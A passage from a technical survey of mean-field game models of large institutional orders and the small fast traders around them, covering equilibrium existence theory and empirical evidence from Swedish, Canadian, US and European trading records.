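I = λ0·X/(1 + ρ·D).

With D = 12 and a half-life of half a day, the opportunists have bought 76% of the fund's order by the time it starts trading. They then sell 92% of the order during the fund's trading day, which leaves them short by 16%, and they buy this back over the last two days. In the experiments too, they sell more than they have accumulated and cover the difference later. Pegoraro and co-authors found a similar pattern in the data, with short positions rising around implementation and falling afterwards.

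The opportunists in effect spread the fund's one-day purchase over twelve days. This lowers the fund's cost if earlier purchases lose most of their effect on the price before the fund trades. The formula above gives the following average price impact paid by the fund, as a percentage of λ0·X:

| Half-life of price impact | Fund alone | With opportunists |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (permanent impact) | 50% | 100% |
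| 8 days | 49% | 49% |
| 1 day | 40% | 11% |
| Half a day | 33% | 6% |
| A tenth of a day | 12% | 1% |

With permanent impact, the opportunists double the fund's cost. Similarly, in the model of Féron and colleagues, small producers who trade at no cost would nearly double a large electricity producer's impact cost. The fund saves the most when the impact has a half-life of about one day. When impact fades much faster, the fund pays little even without help.

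Fiechtner and Blanchet's experiments, which include temporary costs, penalties and trading before the announcement, show the same pattern. The opportunists raise the fund's cost only when price impact fades very slowly, and they save the fund the most when it fades at an intermediate speed. Additional opportunists smooth the price around implementation and generally lower the fund's cost further, but each has a smaller effect than the one before. Their combined trading profits fall as their number grows. The saving does not show up in measures of how closely the fund follows the index, because the index uses the same closing prices.

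These experiments add opportunists of a fixed size, so 20 of them have twice the trading capacity of 10. In the mean-field limit, total capacity stays the same and each trader becomes smaller. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of more competition from that of more capacity. In another test, Fiechtner and Blanchet divide the capacity of 30 such opportunists among 30, 60, 150 and 300 traders. They find that the average holdings and price impact approach their mean-field paths, as the theorem predicts, but they do not report the fund's cost for this case.

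### Disagreement and surprise

The opportunists' combined position depends only on their average beliefs, because their trading rules are linear and individual differences from the average cancel out. More varied beliefs increase trading volume among them but do not affect their total holdings or the price.

In one example, every opportunist expects the fund to be a net seller of Cisco, but the one who expects the smallest sale holds Cisco shares at the announcement, presumably because the others' short sales have made the stock look cheap to that trader.

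The average belief also determines how much of the price change comes before the announcement. If the opportunists on average gave a stock an 80% chance of joining the index, the announcement that it will join raises the expected order by only a fifth of the full order. Better forecasts would shift returns from the announcement to the preceding weeks or months, which is consistent with Greenwood and Sammon's figures. Pegoraro and co-authors found related evidence in the Russell indices, where more of the trading took place after the day the provider ranks companies when a stock's move between indices was harder to predict.

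### Who sells to the fund

The opportunists start and finish without shares, so the fund's shares must ultimately come from other owners. Greenwood and Sammon find that index funds bought 7.53% of the average company added to the S&P 500 in 2020, while total institutional ownership rose by only 0.65%. Other institutions must have sold most of what the funds bought. But these figures compare holdings at the ends of quarters, so an opportunist who bought and sold within a quarter does not appear in them.

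*Who Trades Index Rebalancings?* (Escobar, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) uses records of individual transactions in Colombia to see who traded when MSCI added or removed stocks. Domestic investors absorbed most of the demand, and traders seeking to profit from the index change played only a limited role. Prices reacted strongly to the demand, especially in stocks with more retail investors.

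## When an equilibrium exists and is unique

The index fund makes no choices, so Fiechtner and Blanchet did not have to consider what happens if the large trader departs from its strategy. In most of the other models the large trader does choose, and each model needs its own proof that an equilibrium exists. Mathematicians have developed a general theory of games between one large player and infinitely many small ones, but its broadest theorems do not cover a large trader who simply sells shares.

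### What stays fixed when the large player departs

A deviation by the large player affects every small player at once, while a deviation by one small player leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Whether the mean field changes when the large player deviates depends on what the definition of equilibrium holds fixed.

Nourian and Caines (2013) treat the mean field in their nonlinear theory as a random path driven by the noise in the large player's state. The large player cannot change that noise, so it takes the mean field as given. Delarue and Mou's *Major-minor mean field games* (2025) places Huang's (2010) linear-quadratic construction in the same group. That seems wrong, because the average in Huang's construction responds to the large player's state, so the large player moves the average when it departs from its equilibrium strategy.

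Carmona and Zhu (2016) hold the small players' controls fixed but let the distribution of their states change. This matters if the large player's state directly affects theirs. It usually doesn't in a trading model, because holdings change only through trading, so fixing the trading rates also fixes the holdings.

Carmona and Wang (2017) added a closed-loop version in which the small players keep their decision rules when the large player changes its own. Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta (2018) use this version in *Remarks on Nash equilibria in mean field game models*. Let z be a small player's state, z0 the large player's state and μ the distribution of the small players' states. An equilibrium is a pair of rules, v(t, z, z0, μ) for the small players and v0(t, z0, μ) for the large player. A small player considering another rule takes the paths of z0 and μ as given. The large player, when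 considering another rule, must work out a new path for μ, with all the small players still following v.

Lasry and Lions (2018) started from equations for the players' values. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that a smooth solution of these equations yields a closed-loop equilibrium, and that games with finitely many players lead to the same solution. These results can agree only with the closed-loop version of Carmona's work, though Cardaliaguet and colleagues present them as agreement between all the approaches. Open-loop and feedback equilibria can differ, as they did in the three-date market.

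### Two linked value functions

Let V(t, z, z0, μ) be a small player's lowest expected cost from time t onwards, and V0(t, z0, μ) the large player's. V0 does not depend on z because no single small player affects the large one. The equations for V and V0 are called the *master equations*.

Suppose a small player pays a·v² + f(z, z0, μ) per unit of time and the large player a0·v0² + f0(z0, μ), and that independent noise of intensity σ1 and σ0 disturbs their states. The best rates are v = −(∂V/∂z)/(2a) and v0 = −(∂V0/∂z0)/(2a0), and the master equations are

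∂V/∂t + f − (∂V/∂z)²/(4a) + v0·∂V/∂z0 + (σ1²/2)·∂²V/∂z² + (σ0²/2)·∂²V/∂z0² + M(V) = 0,

∂V0/∂t + f0 − (∂V0/∂z0)²/(4a0) + (σ0²/2)·∂²V0/∂z0² + M(V0) = 0.

M is the rate at which a value changes because the distribution moves. Let D(y) be the effect on the value of nudging the small players whose state is y. Then M is the average, over all small players, of v(t, y, z0, μ)·D(y) + (σ1²/2)·D′(y).

The large player's rate appears in the equation for V, and the small players' rate appears in the equation for V0 through M(V0), so neither equation can be solved without the other. In the linear-quadratic case, V0 depends on μ only through the average z̄, and M(V0) is ∂V0/∂z̄ times the rate of change of z̄. This product gives the term 2Ḡ·Π12 in the Riccati equation for the large player with a hidden inventory.

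With N small players there are N + 1 value functions, each depending on everybody's state. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that they differ from V and V0 by at most

(C/N)·(1 + average distance of the small players' states from zero),

where C does not depend on N. The idea is to insert V and V0 into the equations of the finite game. They nearly satisfy them, because one small player has a weight of only about 1/N in the distribution. *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) had proved convergence without a large player.

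This theorem concerns the true equilibrium of the finite game, unlike most ε-Nash results. But it assumes that both sets of equations have smooth solutions and that terms such as (∂V/∂z)²/(4a) grow at most linearly in the derivative. Quadratic temporary costs make these terms grow quadratically, so the theorem does not apply directly to the trading models.

### Short and long horizons

Smooth solutions exist if the game is short enough. *Splitting methods and short time existence for the master equations* (2020), a companion paper by the same three mathematicians, divides time into small steps and holds the large player's state fixed on every other step. Mou, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations*, reach a short-horizon result with a probabilistic method that also allows noise that may vanish in some directions ("possibly degenerate noise").

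An example without a large player shows what can go wrong later. Suppose each small player pays v²/2 + z²/2 − 2z·z̄, so that it gains by being on the same side as the others. Averaging the best responses gives E″ = −E with E′(T) = 0, and the solution is

E(t) = E(0)·cos(T − t)/cos(T).

There is exactly one equilibrium when T is below π/2. At T = π/2 the denominator is zero, so no equilibrium exists unless E(0) = 0. In that case there are infinitely many, because E(t) = C·sin(t) works for every C.

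Theorems for long horizons exclude such herding with a *monotonicity condition*. Lasry and Lions's version requires

∫[f(z, μ′) − f(z, μ)] d(μ′ − μ)(z) ≥ 0

for any two distributions μ and μ′. Roughly, a position must become more expensive when more players take it. *Displacement monotonicity* instead compares two random states Z and Z′ with distributions μ and μ′, and requires

E[(f_z(Z, μ) − f_z(Z′, μ′))·(Z − Z′)] ≥ 0,

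where E[ ] is an expected value and f_z the derivative of f with respect to the player's own state. For f = φz² + k·z·z̄, the first condition means k ≥ 0 and the second k ≥ −2φ. Displacement monotonicity thus tolerates some herding if the players dislike large positions enough. The example has φ = 1/2 and k = −2 and violates both conditions.

### Why noise in the large player's state helps

The small players' rule has to meet the conditions of the closed-loop definition only along paths that the equilibrium produces. Without noise there is only one such path, so rules like "sell 0.4 whatever happens" in the two-date market satisfy the definition, and the open-loop outcome also counts as a closed-loop equilibrium.

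When noise affects the large player's state, the state can follow by chance any path that the player could produce by deviating from equilibrium. The small players' rule must therefore be a good response on those paths too. Models without this noise have to impose that requirement separately, by working backwards from the close of trading.

Delarue and Mou prove that an equilibrium exists and is unique on a horizon of any length if the small players' costs satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition and the noise strength σ0 exceeds a threshold. Their proof changes the probabilities of the large player's paths so that z0 becomes pure noise and no longer depends on the small players. Stronger noise makes the required change smaller, which limits how strongly the values can react to z0 and μ. The solution can then be built from solutions on short intervals.

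A standard measure of that change is the expected value of ∫v0² dt/(2σ0²). For a trader who sells X shares at an even rate, it equals X²/(2σ0²·T). It is small only if the random changes in the seller's inventory over the day, typically about σ0·√T, are larger than the order. This is a rough guide and not the threshold in the theorem, but real institutions keep such random changes far smaller than that. In Firoozi's simulation, the noise in the institution's holding was negligible.

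The threshold could still rise with the length of the game. Delarue and Mou prevent this by assuming that each side's running costs become independent of the other side's state over time, fast enough that the total remaining influence stays bounded. This assumption doesn't hold for traders who affect each other's prices until the close. The theorem also requires bounded costs and places the small players' states on a torus, a space that wraps around like a circle, whereas a trader's holding can be any number.

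### A condition on both sides together

Meynard (2026), in *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications*, drops the assumption that the influence fades, but requires a stronger monotonicity condition on the small players and the large player jointly.

Suppose a small player's cost is a·v² + φz² + c·z·z0, and the large player's state follows

dz0 = −(k0·z0 + u0) dt + σ0 dW0,

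where u0 is its control and k0 measures how strongly the state returns to zero by itself. Compare any two situations and write Δ for the differences between them. Let p be the marginal cost to a small player of a higher state. Meynard's condition then requires a weight A and a constant κ > 0 such that

2φ·E[(Δz)²] + c·Δz0·Δz̄ + E[(Δp)²]/(2a) + A·k0·(Δz0)² ≥ κ·(E[(Δz)²] + E[(Δp)²] + (Δz0)²).

The first three terms come from the small players and the fourth from the large one. The second term can be negative, so the squares have to outweigh it, which they do if 8φ·A·k0 > c². Any positive pull k0 satisfies this condition if A is large enough, but the noise threshold in the theorem rises with A. If k0 is zero, no A works. A similar condition applies to the costs at the close.

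Under these assumptions, Meynard proves that for every horizon there is a noise threshold above which exactly one *Lipschitz solution* exists. The solution is a pair, the large player's value and the small players' marginal value, that changes at most in proportion to changes in the states and the distribution. It determines an equilibrium, and any other equilibrium in which the small players' rule is also Lipschitz leads to the same trades.

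The same threshold works for all horizons in either of two cases. In the first, the large player discounts the future heavily, which Meynard finds less interesting because such a player hardly cares about the long run. The second case restricts how the large player's running cost depends on its state and the crowd. The restriction holds, for instance, if that cost is the sum of a cost of effort and a cost that depends only on z0 and μ.

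Meynard's solutions may have kinks, and it is unclear whether they become smooth when the costs are smooth. Delarue and Mou obtain smooth solutions of the master equations, but they need smoother costs to do so.

Monotonicity also helps in computing an equilibrium. In the two-date market, repeated correction of expectations failed when λ was too large. It can also fail when one side gains what the other loses, as a seller and its predators roughly do. For example, suppose each step replaces two numbers x and y by x − y/2 and y + x/2. The distance from (x, y) to the equilibrium at (0, 0) grows by 12% a step. Meynard uses an *extragradient* method, which takes a trial step, computes the correction at the trial point and applies it at the original point. In the same example, this method shrinks the distance by 10% a step. For the full game, Meynard proves exponentially fast convergence under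 suitable regularity and monotonicity conditions.

### Players who react to each other's rates

In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the small traders' average rate m adds b·m to everyone's execution price. Each small trader chooses its trading rate v so that 2a·v + b·m = w, where w is what one more share is worth to it above the market price. Each v therefore depends on m, which is itself the average of the v's. This circularity is easy to resolve here, because averaging both sides of the equation gives m = w̄/(2a + b), where w̄ is the average of w.

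For general games of controls, Meynard requires the marginal cost of acting to be strongly monotone. If all small players change their rates by amounts Δv, the expected product of Δv and the resulting change in marginal cost must be at least some positive constant times E[(Δv)²]. With b·m in the price, this expected product is 2a·E[(Δv)²] + b·(Δm)², so the condition holds whenever b ≥ 0. The small players' states and marginal values then determine their rates uniquely, and the rest of the theory still applies.

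Meynard does not cover the case in which the small players' rates respond immediately to the large player's rate and the large player's problem depends on their rates. The two sides then have to find their rates simultaneously. This would happen in a closing auction in which everybody's orders affect everybody's price and the large trader chooses its own order. Fiechtner and Blanchet's model avoids this difficulty because the index fund's order is fixed.

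### A trader whose inventory carries no noise

In most of the trading models, the large trader's holding follows dQ0 = v0 dt. Meynard's theorem does not cover this case because Q0 has no noise. The random news in the price does not make up for this, because it does not disturb the inventory the small traders respond to.

Adding noise to the inventory would not be enough. Inventory shrinks only when somebody sells shares, so k0 is zero and the joint monotonicity condition fails. The theorem also requires the large player's costs to grow at most linearly in its state, which rules out the penalties φ0·Q0² and Γ0·Q0². The small players may have quadratic penalties, because only their marginal costs must grow at most linearly. The result of Mou and colleagues may be easier to adapt, since it allows degenerate noise, but it holds only for short horizons.

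For open-loop equilibria, a direct calculation does better. Take the timetable model of Chen and colleagues, and suppose it had two equilibria. Let ΔQ and ΔE be the differences between them in the large trader's holding and the small traders' average holding. Both are zero at the start and at the close. Multiply the difference of the large trader's equations by λ0·ΔQ and that of the small traders' equations by λ·ΔE, add them and integrate over the day. The result is

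λ0·∫[a0·(ΔQ′)² + φ0·(ΔQ)²] dt + λ·∫[a·(ΔE′)² + φ·(ΔE)²] dt = 0.

A sum of squares can be zero only if every square is zero, so the two equilibria are the same. Since the equations are linear and have as many boundary conditions as they need, uniqueness also guarantees that a solution exists. The equilibrium therefore exists and is unique for all positive values of the impact coefficients, even if φ is zero. Chen and colleagues' proof requires permanent impact to be small, but the result holds without that condition.

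The interaction terms have disappeared for two reasons. The small traders' impact on each other contributes a multiple of ∫ΔE·ΔE′ dt, which is zero because they close their positions. The impacts between the two sides cancel because, apart from the scale factors λ0 and λ, the small traders gain what the large trader loses. Meynard's condition must hold at every moment, so the fact that all traders end with zero positions does not help satisfy it.

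If orders in the two-date market filled at the average of the prices before and after them, λ would drop out of the small traders' round trip in the same way, and the breakdown at λ = 2c would not occur.

The calculation doesn't work for feedback equilibria, because the large trader's equation then contains an extra term for the small traders' reaction, which doesn't cancel. The 2019 model of Huang, Jaimungal and Nourian still depends on its Riccati equations having a finite solution for the whole day.

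### Three methods for linear rules

For linear-quadratic games, researchers can follow Minyi Huang's 2010 construction, solve the master equations, or start from the game with finitely many players. In the last approach, they write down the Riccati equations for N small players and one large player and check whether the solutions exist and stay bounded as N grows. If so, the game has *asymptotic solvability*.

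Huang (2020) proves in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with a Major Player* that the 2010 construction is equivalent to the master equations restricted to quadratic value functions. If the small players are all of one type, the construction has a solution exactly when the game is asymptotically solvable. Firoozi later showed that the closed-loop version of Carmona and co-authors' probabilistic approach also leads to this equilibrium.

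Huang notes that without a large player, the mean-field method may have a solution even though asymptotic solvability fails. The herding example with T = 2 and E(0) = 1 shows how. The average follows cos(2 − t)/cos(2), which passes through zero at t = 0.43 while still falling at a rate of 2.4. A rule that sets the average's rate of change to a finite multiple of the average cannot produce this path, because the average would stop at zero. The usual method without a large player still finds a solution because it solves for a path. Huang's construction with a large player solves for a rule from the beginning, so it fails in the same cases as the finite game.

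The noise intensity does not appear in the Riccati equations of Huang's construction, so a noise-free inventory does not prevent finding linear rules. This is why the feedback models of trading do not need the general theorems. But Huang compares only quadratic solutions, so the result does not rule out other equilibria with nonlinear rules.

### The market models side by side

The last column of the table gives the most a trader could gain by deviating from the mean-field strategy in a market with N small traders.

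| Model | Equilibrium | Price impact | Condition for existence | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Jaimungal and Nourian | Feedback | Permanent, temporary | Riccati equations stay finite | Goes to zero |
| Firoozi and Caines (hidden inventory) | Feedback, based on estimates | Permanent, temporary | Riccati equations and filters have solutions | Goes to zero, if the small traders' common estimation error is ignored |
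| Chen and colleagues (timetable) | Open-loop | Permanent, temporary | Small permanent impact in the published proof; none by the calculation above | Order 1/√N for the large trader |
| Cheng and colleagues (fixed dates) | Open-loop | Permanent, temporary and partly shared | K − 1 linear equations have a solution | Goes to zero, no rate |
| Evangelista and Thamsten | Commitment | Permanent, temporary | Large enough temporary impact and closing penalty | None: solved for finite N |
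| Féron and colleagues (electricity) | Commitment | Permanent, temporary | Explicit solution | Order 1/√N |
| Fiechtner and Blanchet (index fund) | Feedback among the small traders; the fund makes no choice | Transient, temporary and shared | Nobody can profit from their own impact alone | Order 1/N² with matching average beliefs, 1/N with random ones |

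## What trading records show

To test these models, researchers need records that identify both an institution's whole order and the trades of fast firms. Such records are rare, and most of those used so far date from 2011 to 2013. The Stockholm exchange used to publish at the end of each day who had traded with whom. In March 2014 it let its members choose whether to reveal their names, and many fast firms stopped revealing theirs. Even *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, 2026) uses trades from May 2013.

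### Against the order first, then with it

In most of the models, small traders sell ahead of a large seller and buy back later. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, found instead that fast traders in Sweden at first took the opposite side of an institution's order, buying when it sold. They identified ten large high-frequency firms by name and combined the exchange's public records with those of four institutions for the 30 Swedish index stocks from January 2011 to March 2013. The institutions' 5,136 orders averaged $2.2 million, and a typical one took about four hours and 156 trades.

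The table gives the ten firms' average combined position in thousands of dollars. A positive number means they had traded in the same direction as the institution.

| Hours since the order began | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position during buy orders | −16 | −27 | +11 | +70 | +110 |
| Buy orders still running | 2,079 | 1,603 | 785 | 293 | 206 |
| Position during sell orders | −6 | +1 | +47 | +155 | +314 |
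| Sell orders still running | 1,132 | 820 | 276 | 117 | 77 |

The later columns describe a small group of long orders. For sell orders, none of the first three figures differs significantly from zero.

The early position against buy orders is only a little over 1% of the average order, whereas the small traders in Nakamura's example built a short position half as large as the institution's order. The firms are probably short early on because they work as market makers, who post prices at which others can trade. When an institution starts buying, it buys partly from them, which leaves them short. In the models, unnamed outsiders fill this role and are represented only through the temporary-impact coefficients.

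The later trades look more like anticipation, but Van Kervel and Menkveld did not see the firms complete the round trip by selling back to a buying institution. They saw the firms' positions grow and then level off while the order lasted. They consider this closest to *back-running*, a theory by Yang and Zhu in which a fast trader needs time to recognize an informed order, then joins it and profits as the price keeps moving. A position that is still growing after eleven hours has also been held through at least one market close, which most of the intraday models forbid or penalize, although the firms may have hedged it elsewhere.

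The pattern resembles the small traders' cycle between two large orders in Cheng and colleagues' model, but the time scales are very different. The Swedish institutions traded about every 100 seconds while an order was running, so the model's cycle would repeat about 250 times in seven hours. Van Kervel and Menkveld measured positions every half hour, which is too infrequent to detect such a short cycle. They also started counting at the institution's first trade, so their figures leave out any position the firms built beforehand.

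In Canada, fast traders seem to have turned sooner. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied about 1.2 million institutional trades of at least 100,000 Canadian dollars in 181 stocks between January 2012 and June 2013. The data masked traders' identities, so Korajczyk and Murphy identified fast traders mainly by how quickly those traders cancelled orders, typically within 250 milliseconds. From these they selected 68 market makers, whose buy and sell orders roughly balanced.

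Korajczyk and Murphy followed the most active market maker in each stock. When no institutional trade was under way, it closed 21.6% of an ordinary position within 15 minutes. During an institutional trade it closed 32.4%, which shortens the half-life of a position from about 43 minutes to 27. A market maker that has sold shares to a buying institution has to buy shares to close its position, so it competes with the institution. The market makers in the study also bought more during institutional purchases than their inventories alone would explain.

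These speeds are fairly close to those in Cheng and colleagues' model with φ = 10, where a small trader's position halves in about 20 minutes of a 6.5-hour day. That much inventory aversion is therefore realistic, at least for the leading market makers.

There is evidence that high-frequency traders trade ahead of other investors over periods of seconds. Hirschey (2021), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, found that their aggressive trades, which accept a price someone else has posted, come before similar trades by other investors. The effect was stronger when those investors found it harder to disguise their orders, and Hirschey ruled out faster reactions to news as the explanation. *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, a study of the UK market summarised by Markets Media, found similar patterns over seconds and tens of seconds but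 could not rule out faster reactions to news. Neither result is specific to large institutional orders.

### Did the fast traders recognise the order?

A fast firm can trade in the same direction as an institution without knowing the institution is there, for example by following the price. To check this, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each institutional order with a period when none of their four institutions traded the stock but volume, returns, volatility and the balance of buying and selling were similar. Fast traders also traded against price movements in those periods, but they mostly did not go on to build positions in the direction of the price, except in a few long periods matched to sell orders. This makes simple trend-following a less likely explanation for why fast traders trade in the same direction as institutions.

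Van Kervel and Menkveld also conclude that fast traders pick out the best-informed orders. They measured an order's information by how far the price had moved, relative to the market, 24 hours after the order was complete. Among the third of orders with the largest movement, fast traders held an average of $224,000 in the institution's direction after 15 hours. The average for the middle third was $178,000. This did not differ significantly from zero, but only 65 orders in that group were still running, so the contrast between the two groups is weak evidence that fast traders can identify the best-informed orders.

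The measure is also flawed because it includes the lasting effect of the fast traders' own purchases on the price. In the mean-field models, their buying keeps the price up until they sell, even if nobody knows anything about the stock's value.

Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, studied whether other traders detect a large order from the pattern of the smaller trades that make it up. Orders with more predictable patterns cost more to execute. The extra cost was smaller when anticipation was harder, either because there was more noise trading or because US regulators had banned "unfiltered access", which let some fast clients reach exchanges without passing their broker's checks. This difference is better evidence of detection than the correlation between predictability and cost alone.

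In the timetable model of Chen and colleagues, the periodic pattern itself costs the large trader very little because everyone already knows about the order. In a real market, a regular pattern may reveal the order.

A fast firm can detect a large order much sooner when it deals directly with the institution's broker. Battalio, Hatch and Sağlam (2024) studied 20,335 large American orders in *The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers*. For many of these orders, the broker had sent parts to fast firms that trade outside the exchanges, such as Getco and Citadel. Those parts traded at lower cost, but the order as a whole cost more.

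The first few trades with such firms seem to matter most. In a regression by Battalio and colleagues, each additional percentage point of an order's trades that went to these firms added about 0.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) to its cost until that share reached the median, and only about 0.25 after that. One would expect this if a few trades are enough to reveal the order. A broker may also have sent these firms orders that would have been expensive anyway, but a comparison with clients who had forbidden this routing suggests that the effect is at least partly causal. Estimates from a Colorado pension fund's orders from 2015 to 2017 are similar.

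### What fast traders cost an institution

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Canada, where in April 2012 the market regulator began to charge traders partly by the number of messages they sent. Fast traders cut their orders and cancellations by about a fifth. Korajczyk and Murphy compared institutional trades in the three months before and after the change. Doubling the size of a trade raised its cost by 4.7 basis points before the change and by 4.0 after it. However, the part of the cost that does not depend on size rose by 3 basis points, probably because market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Only trades above about $2.1 million, which made up 7% of trades and about 45% of volume, became cheaper overall.

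In the models, a message fee would act much like a higher temporary cost *a* for the small traders. In Nakamura's experiments, raising *a* makes their short position smaller, which should help the institution. The models explain the wider spreads less well, because they hold the large trader's own temporary cost a0 fixed when *a* changes. In Canada, a0 evidently depended on the fast traders too.

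Korajczyk and Murphy found that the effect of size on cost fell by 27.5% for the institutions whose past trades had been the most profitable, but did not fall significantly for the least profitable third. Most large traders in the mean-field models have no private information, so they resemble the institutions that did not clearly benefit.

In Sweden, the average order cost 8.3 basis points. Van Kervel and Menkveld found that an order cost 13 basis points more when fast traders' position in the institution's direction was one standard deviation larger. In dollars, the institution's cost rose by about $4,500 and the ten firms' gross profit rose by about $850, a fifth as much. In Carlin and colleagues' model, a single predator gains at least half of what the seller loses. The share in Sweden may be smaller because other traders also gained. Causation may also run the other way, because an order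 that moves the price a lot is easier to detect.

The Swedish institutions traded about half as fast after the firms switched to their side. Van Kervel and Menkveld take this as a sign that institutions noticed the competition. But the slowdown could have caused the switch, since market makers who no longer have to sell to an institution can start buying back what they sold.

Sagade and colleagues studied 11,724 institutional orders in Europe, each worth at least €100,000 and taking at least two hours. The European regulator had classified the trading firms by business model. An order cost nearly 5 basis points more when the share of its trades in which a fast firm accepted the institution's posted price was 10 percentage points higher. It cost more than 3 basis points less when the share in which the institution accepted a fast firm's posted price was higher by a similar amount.

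In both cases the fast firm takes the other side of the institution's trade, which in the models helps the institution at that moment. In the first case, the fast firms may have bought earlier and then sold to the institution at a higher price, but the counterparty shares alone cannot show this.

These figures are for brokers without computers at the exchange. The extra 5 basis points shrank by more than half for brokers who traded on their own account and had computers there. This supports Cheng and colleagues' premise that the large trader's slowness matters.

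Evidence from other markets is mixed. Sagade and colleagues cite an Australian study in which some fast firms raised institutions' costs and others lowered them, and a London study that found no causal effect. Differences in inventory aversion could produce this mix, as they do in Cheng and colleagues' model, but so could many other differences between firms.

### Orders that everyone expects

Some exchange-traded funds hold futures contracts and must regularly replace those about to expire with later ones. These "rolls" are large, and their dates are known in advance. Bessembinder and colleagues studied prices and individual accounts around the rolls of one large fund. On roll dates, spreads were narrower, more orders were waiting at nearby prices, and the market recovered better from trades. More accounts than usual supplied liquidity, and they found no evidence of systematic predatory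 trading.

Their theory predicts the better conditions around the fund's rolls if temporary impact fades quickly, and Fiechtner and Blanchet's index-fund experiments suggest the same. For the Swedish orders, theory would predict higher costs, because about two-thirds of the price movement remained a day after the order. Both predictions match the records. But the Swedish orders were also secret and probably better informed, and either difference could explain the contrast. A sharper test would compare similar orders in markets where impact fades at different speeds. Even then, the speed may not be fixed within a market, since impact faded faster when traders gathered for the roll.

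### What remains unmeasured

The mean-field approximation requires many small traders, and it is unclear whether real markets have enough of them. Korajczyk and Murphy study 68 market makers, but the most active one in each stock accounted for 28% of fast traders' volume on average, so the group was at best as dispersed as twelve equal firms. In Battalio and colleagues' sample, Getco alone made about 70% of the fast firms' trades. The mean-field solution of the two-date market was off by about 4% with ten equal small traders, but a market with a single dominant fast firm would need a different model.

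There is often more than one large trader. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) followed 30,092 institutional orders in Finnish index stocks in 2007. During an average order, other large orders in the opposite direction made up 17.3% of market volume, and those in the same direction made up 8.2%.

Establishing whether traders are near an equilibrium is even harder. Researchers can observe what fast traders did but not what they expected others to do, so they cannot check the consistency condition directly. Profits are also a poor guide, because traders far from equilibrium may gain almost nothing by changing their trades, as in the two-date market with λ = 1.9.

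The impact coefficients λ0 and λ are hard to separate because the small traders respond to the large one. In the original two-date market, comparing only the institution's early sales with the next price would give an estimated impact of 4/3 instead of the true λ0 of 1. Including the small traders' sales would not help, because they are always two-thirds of the institution's. Separating λ0 from λ requires an event that changes the small traders' behavior for a reason unrelated to the institution's trading, as the Canadian fee did.

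One could estimate the large trader's own coefficients by comparing orders of equal size but different duration. Without rivals, only the temporary cost a0·X²/T depends on duration. Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang (2025), in *Large orders in small markets*, describe cost as a "liquidity surface" over size and duration, allowing for market makers' strategic response. This comparison is limited because institutions choose the duration themselves, and one that expects its information to become public soon will trade faster. Inventory data are similarly limited because the speed at which a small trader closes its position depends mainly on the ratio φ/a, so it can't be used to estimate either coefficient separately.

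Small effects also require very large samples. Global Trading's *Single Dealer Platforms in Execution Algos* reports that confirming a difference of 1 basis point in cost would take about 50,000 full-day orders. For an order that costs 8.3 basis points, a 1 basis point difference is about the same as the 12% increase in the two-date example. The 1% saving from short round trips in Cheng and colleagues' model would be 0.08 basis points on that order. Because the number of orders needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, confirming that saving would take about seven million orders.
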